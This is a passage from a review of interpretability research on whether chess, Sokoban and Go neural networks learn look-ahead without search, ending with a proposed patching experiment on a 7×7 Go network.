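*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's destination had a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle. The effect for the seventh move was small, and a probe for that move did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one, so the seventh move is probably near the limit of what the network represents.

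L12H12 also carries information from the fifth and seventh moves back to the first. It responds to similar patterns of captures wherever they occur in the line, which suggests a reusable method rather than a separate rule for each distance. But L12H12 matters more in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in those that don't. Cruz acknowledges that these experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

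Probes can read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the activations on those moves' squares has no significant direct effect, even though a real search has to consider the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

A search also compares lines. To test whether the network does this, Cruz looked for positions in which it gave two first moves at least 30% each and predicted a different follow-up to each. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all the conditions. Disrupting the follow-up to one first move often made the network favour the other. This suggests that each follow-up supports its own first move, but it is weak evidence that the network compares the two lines. Probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the other move's probability.

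### Correct moves that the network discards

The network may look ahead even when it chooses the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies the logit lens to the same chess network and finds 8,648 difficult puzzles that an intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong. When the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the third move's destination again had an unusually large effect. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

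The late layers seem to override the solution because they favor safe moves. When the researchers changed the activations at layer 13 to reduce the network's emphasis on limiting the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training targets would not have favored the safe moves, since the self-play search would have given the correct moves an average of 93.1% of its visits. Favoring safe moves probably works well in ordinary games and carries over to positions where a sacrifice wins.

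Playing strength also rises late in the network. A player that used the logit lens at layer 11 was rated 1,117 Elo, while the full network reached 2,268. The rise begins at about the depth where L12H12 acts, but other computations in those layers could also explain it.

### Deeper layers do not mean longer look-ahead

Maia-3 is a chess transformer that imitates human players and takes their skill rating as an input, so researchers can ask for stronger play without changing any weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* removes each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn and measures the effect on a move's logit. It then averages the heads' layer numbers, weighted by the size of their effects. If heads in layer 2 accounted for 60% of the total effect and heads in layer 6 for the other 40%, the average would be 3.6.

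As the requested rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper for forks that attack the king and queen at once. This shift alone doesn't show that the network was looking further ahead, because the average also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper for the blunders it ranked highest. Checkmates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts (0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers more than the best alternative move). If the shift measured the length of look-ahead, mate in three should have moved the most.

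### Planning with convolutions

A network can look ahead without attention heads. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a convolutional network that plays Sokoban on an 8×8 grid. The network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps its activations from one turn to the next. A probe reads the 32 activations at a square and predicts whether the network will later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions map routes from the boxes to their targets.

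To test whether the network follows this map, Bush and colleagues used the probes' weights to change its activations. They marked a short route as one the network would never use and the start of a longer route as one it would use. In 200 levels, the network walked the longer route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. For routes along which it pushed a box, the success rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

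*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how convolutions can build a plan in a network that plays Sokoban. Filters extend a route forwards from a box and backwards from a goal. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps, so another route can form.

Each block of a Go network has its own weights, so the network can't extend a plan by running the same filters again, as a recurrent network can. The closest comparison is a 24-block Sokoban network with 32 channels and no recurrence, which Bush and colleagues also tested. Probes for box movements improved until about block 10, and probes for the player's movements until about block 16. Changing the activations could redirect this network too, although the researchers call the results preliminary. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan doesn't have to work against an opponent's best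 reply.

### What changes in a Go network

Patching and probes can be used on a convolutional Go network, but the experiments on attention heads cannot. Path patching could replace those experiments, although the information may be spread over many filters.

In a convolutional network, unlike in the chess transformer, a signal from a distant stone may cross the point where the follow-up move would be played on its way to the first move. Patching that point could then interrupt the signal even if the network represents no future move there.

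Go moves also differ from chess moves in a way that affects the test. A chess move has a starting square and a destination, and the piece heads follow the geometry between them. A Go move adds a stone to an empty point, and the player could often play the follow-up immediately, so the activations at the follow-up's point also affect whether the network plays there now. If a patch raises the follow-up's score, the first move's probability falls even without look-ahead. This test, like the ladder one, should therefore compare the first move's logit with an unrelated move's.

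Existing evidence from Go does not settle whether networks look ahead without search. Leela Zero's channel 118 carries information about ladder breakers, but nobody has shown that the network computes this information by simulating the ladder.

### A proposed test on a 7×7 board

The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are suggestions. It uses a 7×7 network with eight blocks of 64 channels and no liberty or ladder inputs. The diagram shows one possible arrangement, leaving out the other stones:

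```
     A B C D E F G
 7   . . . s . . .
 6   . . . . . . .
 5   . . . . . . .
 4   . c . . . 3 .
 3   . . . . . . .
 2   . . . 1 . . .
 1   . . . . . . .
```

Black's winning first move is at 1 and the follow-up is at 3. Changing the stone at s makes the follow-up fail. The control point c and the follow-up at 3 are equally far from s and equally far from 1, so a signal passing across the board could go through either.

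1. Use an exact solver on late positions with few empty points. Look for positions with one winning first move, one reply that keeps Black's winning margin smallest, and one winning third move after that reply. The third move should lose if Black plays it first.
2. Keep about 300 positions, from different games, in which the policy head gives the first move at least 50% and an early checkpoint gives it less than 10%.
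3. For each position, change one stone at least three points from the follow-up so that the third move fails and the first move no longer wins. Make the same change in every history plane. The early checkpoint's probabilities should hardly change.
4. Run the network on the original board. After each block in turn, replace the 64 activations at the follow-up's point with those from the changed board. Record how far the first move's logit falls relative to an unrelated move's.
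5. Repeat step 4 at the control point and at the first move's point.

Given the distances, the change at s can affect points 3 and c after the first block, but point 1 only after the second. An effect at point 1 after the first block would therefore indicate a bug in the code.

| Measurement | Result favouring shortcuts | Result favouring look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at the follow-up's point | Effect similar to the control point's | Effect at least twice as large |
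| Timing | No consistent order | The follow-up's point matters in middle blocks, and the first move's point later |
| Probe for the third move | No better than a probe on the raw board or the policy head's second choice | Clearly better than both on new positions |
| A different change that gives White a winning reply | The first move's logit hardly changes | The logit falls |

The last row matters because a network could mark the follow-up's point as important to the shape without accounting for White's reply. An intervention like the one in Sokoban would test this further. If a probe can read the third move from the network's activations, a researcher could use the probe's weights to edit those activations to represent a different follow-up, then check whether the network switches to the first move that prepares it. A shortcut based only on the stones would not explain that switch.

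A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the network might spread its representation of the follow-up over several points, and patching only one of them would then have little effect. Patching small areas around the follow-up and control points would help check for this.
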